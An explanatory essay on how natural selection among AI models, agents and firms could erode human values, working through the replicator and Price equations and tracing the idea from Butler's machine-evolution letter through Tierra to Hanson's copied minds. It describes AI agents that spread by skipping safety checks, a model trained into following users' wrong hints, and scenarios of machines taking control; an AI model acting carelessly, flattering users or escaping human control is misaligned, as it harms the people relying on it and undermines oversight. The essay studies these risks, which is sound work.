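# Evolutionary selection among AI agents and the long-run erosion of human values

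## What natural selection needs, and how to calculate its effect on values

Selection among AI systems is the process by which some kinds of system become more common than others because people, or other AI systems, copy them, imitate them or use them more. Developers already copy models in large numbers, alter them, train successors from them and withdraw the ones they find disappointing. Each of these steps changes the mix of systems in use, and so changes the behavior people encounter, such as how honest the systems are or how readily they accept correction. In this debate, a system's "values" are what it aims at or favors in practice, whether or not it has feelings about them.

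The question is whether AI that serves people well could lose ground to AI that is merely better at spreading, even if nobody chooses that outcome. A company might sell two versions of an assistant, one that checks with its user before any risky step and one that goes ahead and finishes sooner. No customer wants reckless assistants to become the norm, but many might pick the faster one for the task at hand, and the company would build its next version from whichever sold better. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues from pressures of this kind that advanced AIs will tend to be selfish. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend a similar warning against the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks the danger is further off than they do. Both sides rely on claims about what selection requires and how fast it works,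 which can largely be checked with simple algebra.

### Three conditions

An AI system's fitness is how fast its type spreads through copying, imitation or further use. Fitness doesn't imply merit, since a computer virus can be very fit. Inheritance means that successors resemble the systems they came from more than they resemble the rest of the population. A lineage is a system and everything that people or machines have copied, trained or designed from it.

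The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of what natural selection needs in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals must vary, variants must survive and reproduce at different rates, and there must be a correlation between parents and offspring. Variation, differences in fitness and inheritance are now called the Lewontin conditions, and natural selection occurs wherever they hold. They do not require genes, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would do. Nor do they require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. So abundant computing power would not by itself stop selection among AI systems.

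Lewontin's first version of the list required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that this is unnecessary. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, average height rises, even if height brings no advantage in the next generation. He also drops any requirement that variation be random. Selection can act on variants that somebody designed for a purpose, though it then explains less of the result. He also points out that a difference in reproductive speed alone is a difference in fitness. If every individual splits into two, but one type takes a day and the other takes two days, the faster type takes over, although each individual leaves exactly two offspring. He later treated being Darwinian as a matter of degree, which critics of the AI argument have found useful.

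### Individuals and generations in AI

The trained model, the file of numerical parameters that a training run produces, is probably the closest thing AI has to an organism. Dalla Riva (2026) develops this comparison in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. The population is the set of existing models and their variants. Models reproduce through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), distillation (training a new model on an older one's outputs) or the training of a next generation. Changes of architecture, data or training method act as mutations. Successors inherit more than parameters. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) counts training data, design motifs and fine-tuning objectives as a shared genetic stock. Improvements that a system learns can also pass straight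 to its successors, which rarely happens in animals. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this channel Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

Natural selection could act on running agents and the companies that deploy them, as well as on models. A running agent is a model working on a task, with its instructions, memory and tools, and one model may run as thousands of agents at once. The companies also vary and imitate one another.

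| What selection acts on | What successors inherit | Where variation comes from | What fitness amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Parameters, data, training methods | Fine-tuning, new data, new designs | How often developers build on the model |
| Running agents | Instructions, memory, settings | Edits by users or by other agents | How many similar agents people or programs start |
| Companies | Methods, staff, business strategy | Different bets on products and safety | Growth, and imitation by rivals |

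Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators from interactors. A replicator makes copies of itself, while an interactor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains, interacts as a whole with its environment and so affects which copies get made. By these definitions, a model's parameters are replicators and the running agent is an interactor, because users judge the agent's work, and their judgments affect whether the model spreads or disappears.

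Selection at different levels can favor different traits. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the mold *Aspergillus* that crowds out the normal kind inside a cell but kills any mold that carries only the mutant. Selection among particles therefore favors the mutant, while selection among molds works against it. Likewise, a careless AI agent might win more tasks inside a firm, while firms that rely on such agents lose lawsuits and customers. Which pressure prevails is an empirical question that depends on how fast each one acts, and agents can multiply in minutes while a company may take years to fail.

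Dalla Riva cautions that a single training run is more like an organism's growth than like evolution, because the selection he describes acts on whole models and their lineages. He also cautions that his mathematical assumptions fit small laboratory populations better than commercial markets, where tasks change quickly and engineers may alter the goal partway through.

### The replicator equation

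Take a population in which half the systems are careful and half are careless. In each generation a careful system leaves 1.0 successors on average and a careless one 1.1. To see where this leads, write x for a type's share of the population, f for its fitness and F for average fitness, which is every type's fitness weighted by its share. If the population has N members, a type starts with Nx of them and leaves Nxf successors. The whole population leaves NF. The type's new share, x′, is therefore

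x′ = x f / F

and subtracting the old share gives the change:

x′ − x = x (f − F) / F.

This is the discrete form of the replicator equation, and mathematicians call the resulting behavior replicator dynamics. A type's share of the population grows when its fitness is above the average and shrinks when it is below. The x in front means a type with no members cannot grow, however fit it would be.

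At the start F is 1.05, so in one generation the careless share goes from 50% to 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05, or about 52.4%. The ratio of careless to careful systems grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation, so after 50 generations it is 1.1 to the fiftieth power, or about 117 to 1. Even if only one system in a thousand were careless at the start, its descendants would be in the majority after about 73 generations. Fifty generations take 50 years if each is a yearly model release, but less than two months if each is a daily round of copying agents.

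So far every successor has copied its parent perfectly. Suppose instead that developers find 5% of the careless offspring in each generation and retrain them to be careful. If p is the careless share, only 95% of careless offspring stay careless, and the next share is

p′ = 0.95 × 1.1p / (1 + 0.1p) = 1.045p / (1 + 0.1p).

The share stops changing when the denominator equals 1.045, which happens at p = 0.45, so careless systems settle at 45% of the population. Each further percentage point of conversion lowers this equilibrium share by 11 percentage points, until it reaches zero at a conversion rate of one in eleven, or about 9.1%. Above that rate, careless systems die out because each leaves fewer than 1.0 careless successors, which is fewer than the number of careful successors a careful system leaves.

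| Careless share after | 1 generation | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 52.4% | 72.2% | 91.6% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 5% conversion | 49.8% | 48.1% | 46.5% | 45.5% | 45.1% |
| 10% conversion | 47.1% | 30.6% | 18.4% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

A modest-looking correction rate can therefore outweigh a 10% fitness advantage, provided that developers can recognize carelessness and keep correcting it. If they stopped once the careless share of the population had settled at 45%, that share would pass 90% about 25 generations later.

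### The Price equation

The replicator equation tracks the share of each type. Biologists use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, to track the average of a trait and to separate the effect of selection from changes between parent and offspring. The derivation here follows Andy Gardner's *Price's equation made clear* (2020).

Each parent system has a number i. Let qᵢ be its share of the parent population and zᵢ the value of some trait, here 1 for a careless system and 0 for a careful one. The average of z is then the share of careless systems. Let qᵢ′ be the share of the next generation that descends from parent i. Parent i's relative fitness is wᵢ = qᵢ′ / qᵢ, which is the same as f / F above and averages 1 across the population. Let Δzᵢ be the average trait value of i's offspring minus zᵢ.

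The parents' average trait is the sum of qᵢzᵢ. The offspring's is the sum of qᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ), or equally of qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ). Subtract the first from the second and write E for an average over all parents:

change in average z = E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz).

Since w averages 1, the first two terms are the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and that is the definition of a covariance. Hence the Price equation:

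change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The selection term, Cov(w, z), is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more descendants. If offspring were exact copies of their parents, this term would account for all of the change in the trait's average. The transmission term, E(wΔz), is the average difference in the trait between parents and offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent has. It includes the effects of mutation, retraining, redesign and accidents of learning.

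In the first generation of the example, the selection term is +0.0238 with or without conversion. The transmission term is zero with perfect copying and −0.0262 with 5% conversion, so with conversion the careless share falls by 0.0024. Once the careless share has settled at 45%, the selection term is +0.0237 and the transmission term is −0.0237. An observer who saw the share hold steady for years might conclude that selection had stopped, when it would still be favoring carelessness about as strongly as before, with the developers' conversions offsetting it.

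This is also why the Lewontin conditions guarantee selection but not change. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealth runs in families and richer people have more children, but children tend to be a little poorer than their parents. Variation, inheritance and fitness differences are all present, but the distribution of wealth does not change.

The transmission term can work against human values as well as for them. Suppose careful and careless systems spread equally fast, but 5% of careful systems' successors turn out careless each generation, perhaps because of sloppy training. The careful share would fall from half to under 4% in 50 generations without any selection. This cumulative change in what successive generations aim at or favor is value drift, and it may require different remedies than selection does.

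Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms, and cannot be used to predict anything without the fitnesses and the pattern of inheritance. Critics have compared it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to hear that. For AI, the equation is useful because it shows what a claim that selection will erode a value has to establish. There must be a negative covariance between the value and how much agents spread, and transmission must not cancel its effect.

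### Fisher's theorem and its limits

If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term becomes Var(f) / F, the variance of fitness divided by its average. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher named in 1930. It states that the rise in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Variance is never negative, so selection alone cannot lower average fitness. In the example with perfect copying, average fitness starts at 1.05 and the variance is 0.0025. The formula gives a rise of about 0.0024, which matches the new average of 1.0524.

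Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes, as Price later made clear. For decades biologists took it to mean that a population's fitness always rises. Fisher himself accounted separately for a worsening environment, and *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) adds a term for new mutation. In the example with 5% conversion, average fitness falls from 1.05 to 1.0498 in the first generation, although selection contributes the same 0.0024 as before.

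In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models AIs that design their successors while people allocate the computing power. He explains why the gap could be wide for AI. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, but an AI that designs its successor may produce something with little in common with itself. The transmission term can then far outweigh the selection term, in either direction. Even in biology, Harris notes, a type with high fitness can lose to a less fit type if most of its offspring mutate into something worse while the other's offspring stay viable. In the extreme case, each successor has a 50% chance of being careless, whatever its parent was. The careless share then stays at 50%, however large the advantage of careless AIs, because carelessness isn't inherited.

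In the example, the conversion that lowers average fitness also keeps careful systems in the majority, so none of this is necessarily bad for people.

### Selfishness without motives, and traits nobody wants

In this literature, selfish behavior is behavior that helps a system propagate while harming others. Hendrycks defines it by what a system does, regardless of intent. An assistant that spreads because it skips safety checks is selfish in this sense if its mistakes harm other people, even if it doesn't want anything.

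Selection can favor such behavior even when every member of the population ends up worse off. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) describes a population in which each individual does better by being more selfish than its neighbors. Selfish types multiply, everyone then lives among more selfish neighbors, and average fitness goes down. The same can happen with the careful and careless systems. Suppose careless mistakes damage public trust in all AI, so that every system's fitness falls by 0.2 times the share of systems that are careless. Careless systems are still 0.1 fitter than careful ones at every point, so with perfect copying they still take over. But fitness is 1.0 when every system is careful and only 0.9 when every system is careless, so the careless systems end up spreading more slowly than the careful ones did at the start.

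Traits can also rise because they accompany whatever people are selecting for. When the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, floppy ears and spotted coats appeared within a few generations. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, compare the foxes with language models in training. In their experiments the "population" is the set of answers that one model might give. Reinforcement learning, a method of training that makes rewarded answers more probable, shifts the weights of those answers much as reproduction shifts the shares of types, and the Price equation applies to it directly. (That is compatible with Dalla Riva's view of training as growth, since the identity holds for any population whose shares change.)

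They first built a small simulation in which the reward depended on a hidden quality but not on a second trait. The trait increased when it tended to accompany high quality and decreased when it tended to accompany low quality. They then trained a small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's hint, and only correct answers earned a reward. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When the hints were absent or right at most 25% of the time, the effect was close to zero. The selection term, summed over 100 training steps, matched the measured change to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means always following the hint.

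The second experiment is only partly a case of a trait spreading through its link to a rewarded one, because following a mostly reliable hint did help the model to be right during training. But nobody had asked for a model that agrees with users when they are wrong, and the reward included no term for agreement. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an unwanted trait appears, which requires that somebody has thought to measure that trait.

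## Machine evolution from Samuel Butler in 1863 to the digital organisms of the 1990s

People began to worry about machine evolution almost as soon as they had a theory of evolution. In 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler applied the theory to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler was a young English sheep farmer there. In his account, machines evolve because people choose the ones that are useful to them, and this choice takes the place of natural selection among plants and animals. He thought, for example, that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. This is an early description of what writers on AI now call the breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria of success and control reproduction.

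Butler nevertheless thought machines would end up in charge. People were making them more powerful and more self-regulating every day, and more and more people spent their lives tending them. In time, he wrote, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

Butler suggested that living under machines as animals live under people might be quite comfortable. People on the whole treat the animals they depend on well, and machines would likewise depend on people to fuel them, repair them and build their successors. Mathematical models published in 2026 test this conjecture. But Butler saw that the dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and he thought people would be keen to bring that about. His comparison with horses is also less reassuring now, since most working horses disappeared once engines could do their jobs. He ends his letter by calling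 for every machine to be destroyed at once, adding that if this is impossible, people are already enslaved.

### Competition among the owners

Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. The chapters consist mainly of extracts from the treatise that persuaded them. In the first, *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's author says he fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. In the second, *The Machines*, he answers the objection that machines have no reproductive system. He argues that red clover has one even though it can't reproduce without the bumblebee, because the bee is part of that system. People, he says, are likewise part of the machines' reproductive system. The same reasoning applies to AI models, which spread because engineers copy them.

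He also considers an objection that critics of the AI argument still make, which is that machines must remain servants because they exist only through their usefulness and die out when they stop serving people. He replies that people compete with one another, and those who use the best machines outcompete those who neglect them. People therefore go on improving machines even if they would be better off with fewer of them. He thinks people already need machines at least as much as machines need people, and that if humanity lost every machine and the knowledge to make new ones, almost everyone would be dead within six weeks.

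Butler's most important contribution to the present debate is probably the idea that competition spreads the machines that help their owners against other owners, which can differ from the machines that are good for people in general. A customer who picks a faster but careless AI assistant for the task at hand is in the same position as Butler's factory owner.

It isn't clear how seriously Butler meant any of this. Some reviewers thought he was trying to make Darwin's theory look absurd, which he denied in a letter to Darwin in May 1872. He called the idea that machines would supplant people "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He said his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler, and that he wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. But he was apologizing to a man he admired, and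 he had also tried out other views of machines. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, describes an 1865 article in which Butler treated machines as extra limbs that improve their owners. Commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin or criticize him, but the validity of the argument about competition doesn't depend on his intent.

### Selection without a breeder

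Butler's machines need people to choose among them, but around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, described machines that could evolve without human selection. As *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts, he read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge. In it he imagined a machine that could learn and could make others like itself. The copies would vary slightly by accident. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and probably run the longest, and natural selection would then be "in full operation". Marshall's machines therefore meet all three Lewontin conditions. He was more hopeful than most later writers, since he thought selection might help such machines cooperate and even develop sympathy and moral character. Few people could take up the idea, because the paper stayed unpublished until 1994.

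The Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov imagined a worse outcome in his story *Crabs on the Island* (1958). An inventor releases a self-copying robot crab on a desert island stocked with metal for it to feed on, hoping that competition among its descendants will produce better weapons. According to the plot summary in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the story ends with a large crab killing him for the metal in his false teeth. The inventor chose the island and the food, but competition favored crabs that could get metal from any source, so the crab needed no malice to kill him.

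In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), the crew of a starship finds a planet where robots from an alien expedition have evolved for millions of years, beyond anyone's control because their makers are long dead. The crew can't defeat the survivors, swarms of tiny, simple machines that outlasted larger and cleverer ones. Lem added the idea that selection need not favor intelligence.

Other writers described economic competition. The narrator of George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race" (1879) foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves and take over people's work, starting with the less skilled kinds and ending with the most intellectual. Working without consciousness gives the machines an advantage, and Eliot's speakers discuss whether consciousness is an "idle parasite" that people would do better without. The planet could end up full of intricate activity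 that nobody experiences, a possibility that later writers on copied minds returned to. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), expected commercial and military rivalry to drive the selection of machines. He argued that machines as clever as people would be cheaper to make and maintain, and that a country that refused to develop them would lose to countries that did. His reasoning resembles that in *Erewhon*, but Moravec welcomed the outcome and thought of the machines as humanity's children.

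The computer scientist Alan Turing also referred to Butler in a 1951 lecture, when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. He thought that machines would soon outstrip people once they could think at all. This argument does not involve selection, so it requires different evidence.

### How a machine can copy itself

None of these writers explained how a machine could make a complete copy of itself. A machine that carries a full plan of itself seems to need a plan of the plan as well, and so on forever. *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of the same history, explains that the mathematician John von Neumann had solved this problem by 1948. His machine has a builder, a copier, a controller and a tape that describes all three. The builder reads the tape as instructions and constructs a new builder, copier and controller. The copier duplicates the tape without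 interpreting it, and the duplicate goes to the new machine. The controller coordinates the two jobs. Since the machine uses the tape both as instructions and as an object to copy, the tape never has to describe itself.

The design also allows for inheritance, because a change to the tape shows up in the offspring and can pass to all of their descendants. A population of such machines can therefore evolve. Von Neumann wanted this because he hoped for machines that could solve harder and harder problems, and the tape can describe extra parts for any task. But a change in the description of those parts can alter the task without making the machine any worse at reproducing, and nothing in the design keeps later generations working on the original task.

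Von Neumann worked out a detailed version on a grid of cells, each in one of a small number of states. A single machine with its tape needed about 200,000 cells, and nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995.

The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli got evolution running much sooner by starting with something far simpler. He worked first on graph paper and then, from 1953, on the computer von Neumann's group built at Princeton. In his first scheme, a row of squares held whole numbers, and each number copied itself into the square that many places away, so a 3 copied itself three squares away. When two numbers landed on the same square, a different number replaced them, which served as a mutation. The scheme had reproduction and heritable variation, but the numbers never developed into anything more complex. Barricelli then made each number's reproduction depend on a helper number nearby.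 Groups formed that could reproduce only together, and parasites appeared among them.

### Tierra

Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which the organisms are short computer programs. He wrote only the first, an ancestor 80 instructions long. According to Ray (1995), 48 of those instructions do nothing when they run. They form groups of four that serve as address labels, which the program uses to find its beginning, its end and its copying code. The program measures itself, reserves a block of free memory, copies itself into that block and releases the copy as an independent program before starting on the next.

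The programs take turns at the processor, and when memory fills up the system deletes some of them to make room. Copying is slightly unreliable, so offspring sometimes differ from their parents. These rules are enough for natural selection, and Ray set no goal for the programs.

Shorter programs soon evolved, because they take less time to copy. The smallest that could still reproduce on its own had 22 instructions, and according to the University of Delaware's Messenger it reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. With free memory and equal turns at the processor, one such program and its offspring could therefore double in number five times before the ancestor had finished its first copy, which would give it 31 descendants. (Longer programs also appeared, including one of more than 23,000 instructions, but some of the larger types quickly died out.)

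Other programs, called parasites, became shorter by losing their copying code. A typical parasite has 45 instructions. When it searches for the label that marks the copying code, it finds a neighbor's label and runs the neighbor's code. The advantage of being a parasite shrinks as parasites become common, because hosts become scarce and many parasites fail to find one.

Some hosts then evolved a defense, which Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, describes in its archive. Their copying code discards its record of the program's location and length, so a parasite that runs this code loses that information about itself. The host has to measure itself again before every copy, which takes extra processor time. In some runs, parasites got around the defense by evolving to remeasure themselves too. Other hosts let a parasite run their code and then captured its processor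 time, so the parasite copied the host.

Where these hosts had taken over, programs evolved that could reproduce only in cooperative groups. Ray reports that cheats then invaded the groups. He had designed none of this, and he told Messenger that the variety surprised him.

In Tierra, any code that didn't help a program reproduce was a burden on it. If Ray had added 20 instructions that did something useful for people, any offspring that lost them would probably have spread faster. Ray suggested evolving commercial software by inserting pieces of it into the programs, but a breeder would then have to reward the useful part.

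The physicist J. D. Bernal predicted in 1929 that people would let artificial life evolve freely only in experiments. As the journalist Steven Levy recounts in *Artificial Life* (1992), some of Ray's colleagues feared that even experimental programs would escape onto computer networks. Two researchers at Los Alamos, Christopher Langton and J. Doyne Farmer, proposed running the programs on a simulated computer as a safeguard. Tierra works this way, and an ordinary machine can't execute its programs' instructions directly.

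### Farmer and Belin's warning

Farmer, a physicist, and the lawyer Alletta Belin soon made the first argument close to the present one. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution*, Farmer and Belin (1991) predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Unlike the programs in Tierra, these organisms would have at least partly conscious control over their own reproduction. They could pass on acquired improvements, and *More Recent Developments* explains that Farmer and Belin even considered organisms that deliberately redesign their own kind. Both abilities would make change extremely fast.

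Farmer and Belin thought that artificial organisms could affect humanity and the biosphere more than the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons had. They wrote that these organisms could become "the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity", and they urged people to start shaping the outcome at once. Hendrycks's later argument is more pessimistic because he thinks that selection tends to favor selfish systems.

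The experiments of the time could support only part of such a warning. Instruction sets like the one Ray used in Tierra can in principle carry out any computation, and he suggested that evolving code could reach any level of complexity. But according to *More Recent Developments*, no artificial system had shown anything like the open-ended evolution of living things by 2020. Such systems tended to produce a burst of novelty and then settle down.

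Tierra shows that selfish behavior can arise in software without anyone designing it. But its programs copied themselves freely inside a sandbox, and nobody checked whether they were useful. This is the ecosystem scenario, in which success depends on an open environment and no one controls reproduction. Commercial AI systems, by contrast, spread largely because people choose them for the work they do. Tierra came up again in 2026, in a dispute over whether it is a good guide to AI.

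Barricelli had tried something a little closer to that in 1959 and 1960. He made his groups of numbers play a simple two-player game, Tac Tix, whenever they competed for a square, and the winner reproduced there. In several runs, a growing share of the groups played with some skill. The results varied, though, and in at least one run a parasite evolved that kept its hosts from improving at the game.

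## From 1994: copied minds, subsistence wages and the loss of leisure and consciousness

Six years after Moravec's *Mind Children*, Robin Hanson, later an economics professor, asked what would happen to wages if employers could copy their workers. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines scientists who can model a synapse or a small cluster of brain cells but don't understand how the whole brain produces thought. They take a real brain apart, record its units and connections, and run the model on a computer. The resulting upload, or emulation, responds to a task as the original person would, so it can do that person's job. Uploads and AIs are both digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and can be copied.

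Hanson expected emulations to arrive first because he thought designing intelligence from scratch would be very hard. In a later talk, he said that veteran AI researchers typically told him their field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, which implied a wait of two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster than that, and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his economic argument depends only on minds being productive and cheap to copy, so it applies to AI to the extent that AI can replace workers.

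The talk was about Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), which works out the emulation economy in detail, down to how fast different emulated workers would run and how big the cities would be. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), granted the premise for the sake of argument and still found the book's reasoning not very rigorous. Fitch points out in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson himself, in the book, puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

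### Copying until the wage equals the running cost

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school and can start work at once. If lawyers earn more than a copy costs to run, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. As long as that is true, somebody gains by making another copy, and each new copy lowers the wage a little.

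Copying stops when the wage falls to the lowest level that any competent upload will accept. That level can't stay below the cost of running an upload, which is mainly hardware and power. Most lawyers might refuse to copy themselves for such low pay, but a few who accept can fill the market with copies. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one person.

Hanson describes output as roughly a product of powers of labor and capital. A common version is

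Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is the number of workers. (The workers' own hardware counts here as a running cost.) In a competitive market the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is (2/3) × (K/L)^(1/3). It therefore depends on how much capital there is per worker.

Suppose the number of workers doubles every month for a year while capital stays fixed. Twelve doublings multiply the workforce by 4,096. The cube root of 4,096 is 16, so the wage falls to one sixteenth of its old level, while total output rises 256-fold. If the wage started at 16 times the running cost, copying stops at this point. If it started at 100 times the running cost, copying continues until there are a million workers for each original one, which takes about 20 months.

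The outcome after a year is different if capital grows too:

| Capital after 12 months | Total output | Wage | Income per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 256 times | 1/16 | 256 times |
| 64 times (doubles every two months) | 1,024 times | 1/4 | 16 times |
| 4,096 times (doubles every month) | 4,096 times | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Wages fall unless capital grows as fast as the number of minds. If capital grows more slowly, the extra capital leads to more copies, and the wage still falls to the running cost. Likewise, in this model, an invention that doubles everyone's productivity while capital and running costs stay the same leads to eight times as many minds, each earning what it earned before. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect natural resources to become the limiting factor, since factories can't make more of them.

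Economists call this state a Malthusian equilibrium: a population has grown until its members earn only what it costs to maintain them. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, and ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) traces the idea to his *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Incomes have risen over the last two centuries even without population control, but Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that this is a temporary exception. People reproduce slowly, and most don't want as many children as they could support. Neither has to be true of digital minds, whose numbers could double in days. The preference for fewer children isn't universal among people either. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, averaged nine children per family for about a century.

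Wages could stay above the running cost in several ways. The copies of one person might agree to limit their numbers, as a software company limits free copies of its product, and so recover what they spent on training. In creative work, a variety of minds might be worth more than a million identical ones. Hanson mentions both possibilities and notes that copies need time to learn each new job. These exceptions depend on scarce skills, and a rival with a similar skill and fewer scruples about copying would undermine them.

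Pascual Restrepo reached a related result for AI in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, computers can eventually do all economically valuable work, and human wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. That wage could be high or very low, depending on how much computing power the job takes and what else people could use that power for.

### Which minds multiply

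People differ in how little pay they would accept, how hard they would work and how they would feel about being one of a million copies. As wages fall, those who demand more stop copying themselves, and the population comes to consist of descendants of the few who still find copying worthwhile. Hanson expects the dominant values to be those of capable people who value life even when it is hard. Copies inherit these values almost perfectly, so in terms of the Price equation, nearly all of the early change comes from selection rather than transmission. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for uploads who are likely to repay.

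Hanson thinks selection favors whatever earns a lineage the highest long-term return, including spending on skills and on leisure that pays for itself. An upload who makes copies just because she likes having them would multiply for a while and then run out of money. Selection also eliminates what he calls "frills", spending that doesn't raise long-term productivity enough to cover its cost. Children would probably be a frill, since an adult copy can start work immediately.

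Selection would also change attitudes to death. It would sometimes be worthwhile to create a copy for a risky venture and delete it if the venture fails. One upload might regard that as dying, while another might compare it to forgetting a party because she was too drunk, since she would lose only her experiences since the last copy. Hanson expects the second attitude to spread.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains why emulations that accept deletion could have a large competitive advantage. A firm could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. The copies don't get tired or bored, or need sleep. Shulman estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. If it tripled output, competition could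 push the price of such work down to a third of what an emulation that insisted on staying alive would need to charge.

Firms could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Shulman therefore expects competition to favor superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some people may already hold beliefs that would make such sacrifice acceptable to them. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

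Members of a superorganism would be selfless toward one another, but the group could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense and dangerous to everyone else. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That loss would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could treat it as routine deletion and use the spoils of war to replace the dead.

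### Bostrom's two scenarios

Hanson's uploads still think and feel like people, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether that would last. In his first scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts can rent an arithmetic module when the accounts are due. It can then hire a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to examine its goals and make its decisions. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. Uploads that perform every function themselves are like people who grow their own vegetables, and more efficient uploads slowly outcompete them.

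Eventually, nothing resembling a human mind may remain. There would be specialized modules and vast networks of them, perhaps far cleverer than people, and Bostrom fears that none would be conscious. Hardly anyone thinks a corporation itself feels pain, although it contains conscious people. If corporations no longer contained conscious people, the economy could keep growing with nobody to benefit.

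In his second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers remain conscious but do almost nothing that makes life worth living for people today. People enjoy humor, games, art, friendship and sport because these inclinations helped their ancestors, or at least didn't hold them back. In a future economy, the fittest way of life might instead be nonstop, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal of some measure of output.

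Bostrom calls minds that keep both consciousness and such interests eudaemonic agents, from a Greek word for flourishing. These agents might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive, even in the same numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks toward zero. He thinks the second outcome would also be a disaster, because other agents would use up resources that could have supported good lives. He says nobody has good grounds for assuming that evolution will avoid these outcomes, though he doesn't claim that either is likely. If evolution leads to them by default, he argues, only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could reliably prevent them.

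### Alexander's general rule

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) argues that the same process operates wherever competition is intense enough. He took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for systems that everyone hates and nobody can leave. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm $1, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone uses one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who disconnects his filter earns $999 while the others earn $699. Others copy him, and once 400 have disconnected, each of those 400 earns only $600, less than if all the filters had stayed on.

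Another of Alexander's examples is closer to Hanson's. Rats live on an island with plenty of food and spend their time composing works of art. Their numbers grow until the island is full. Then some rats give up art to spend more time looking for food, and they outbreed the rest.

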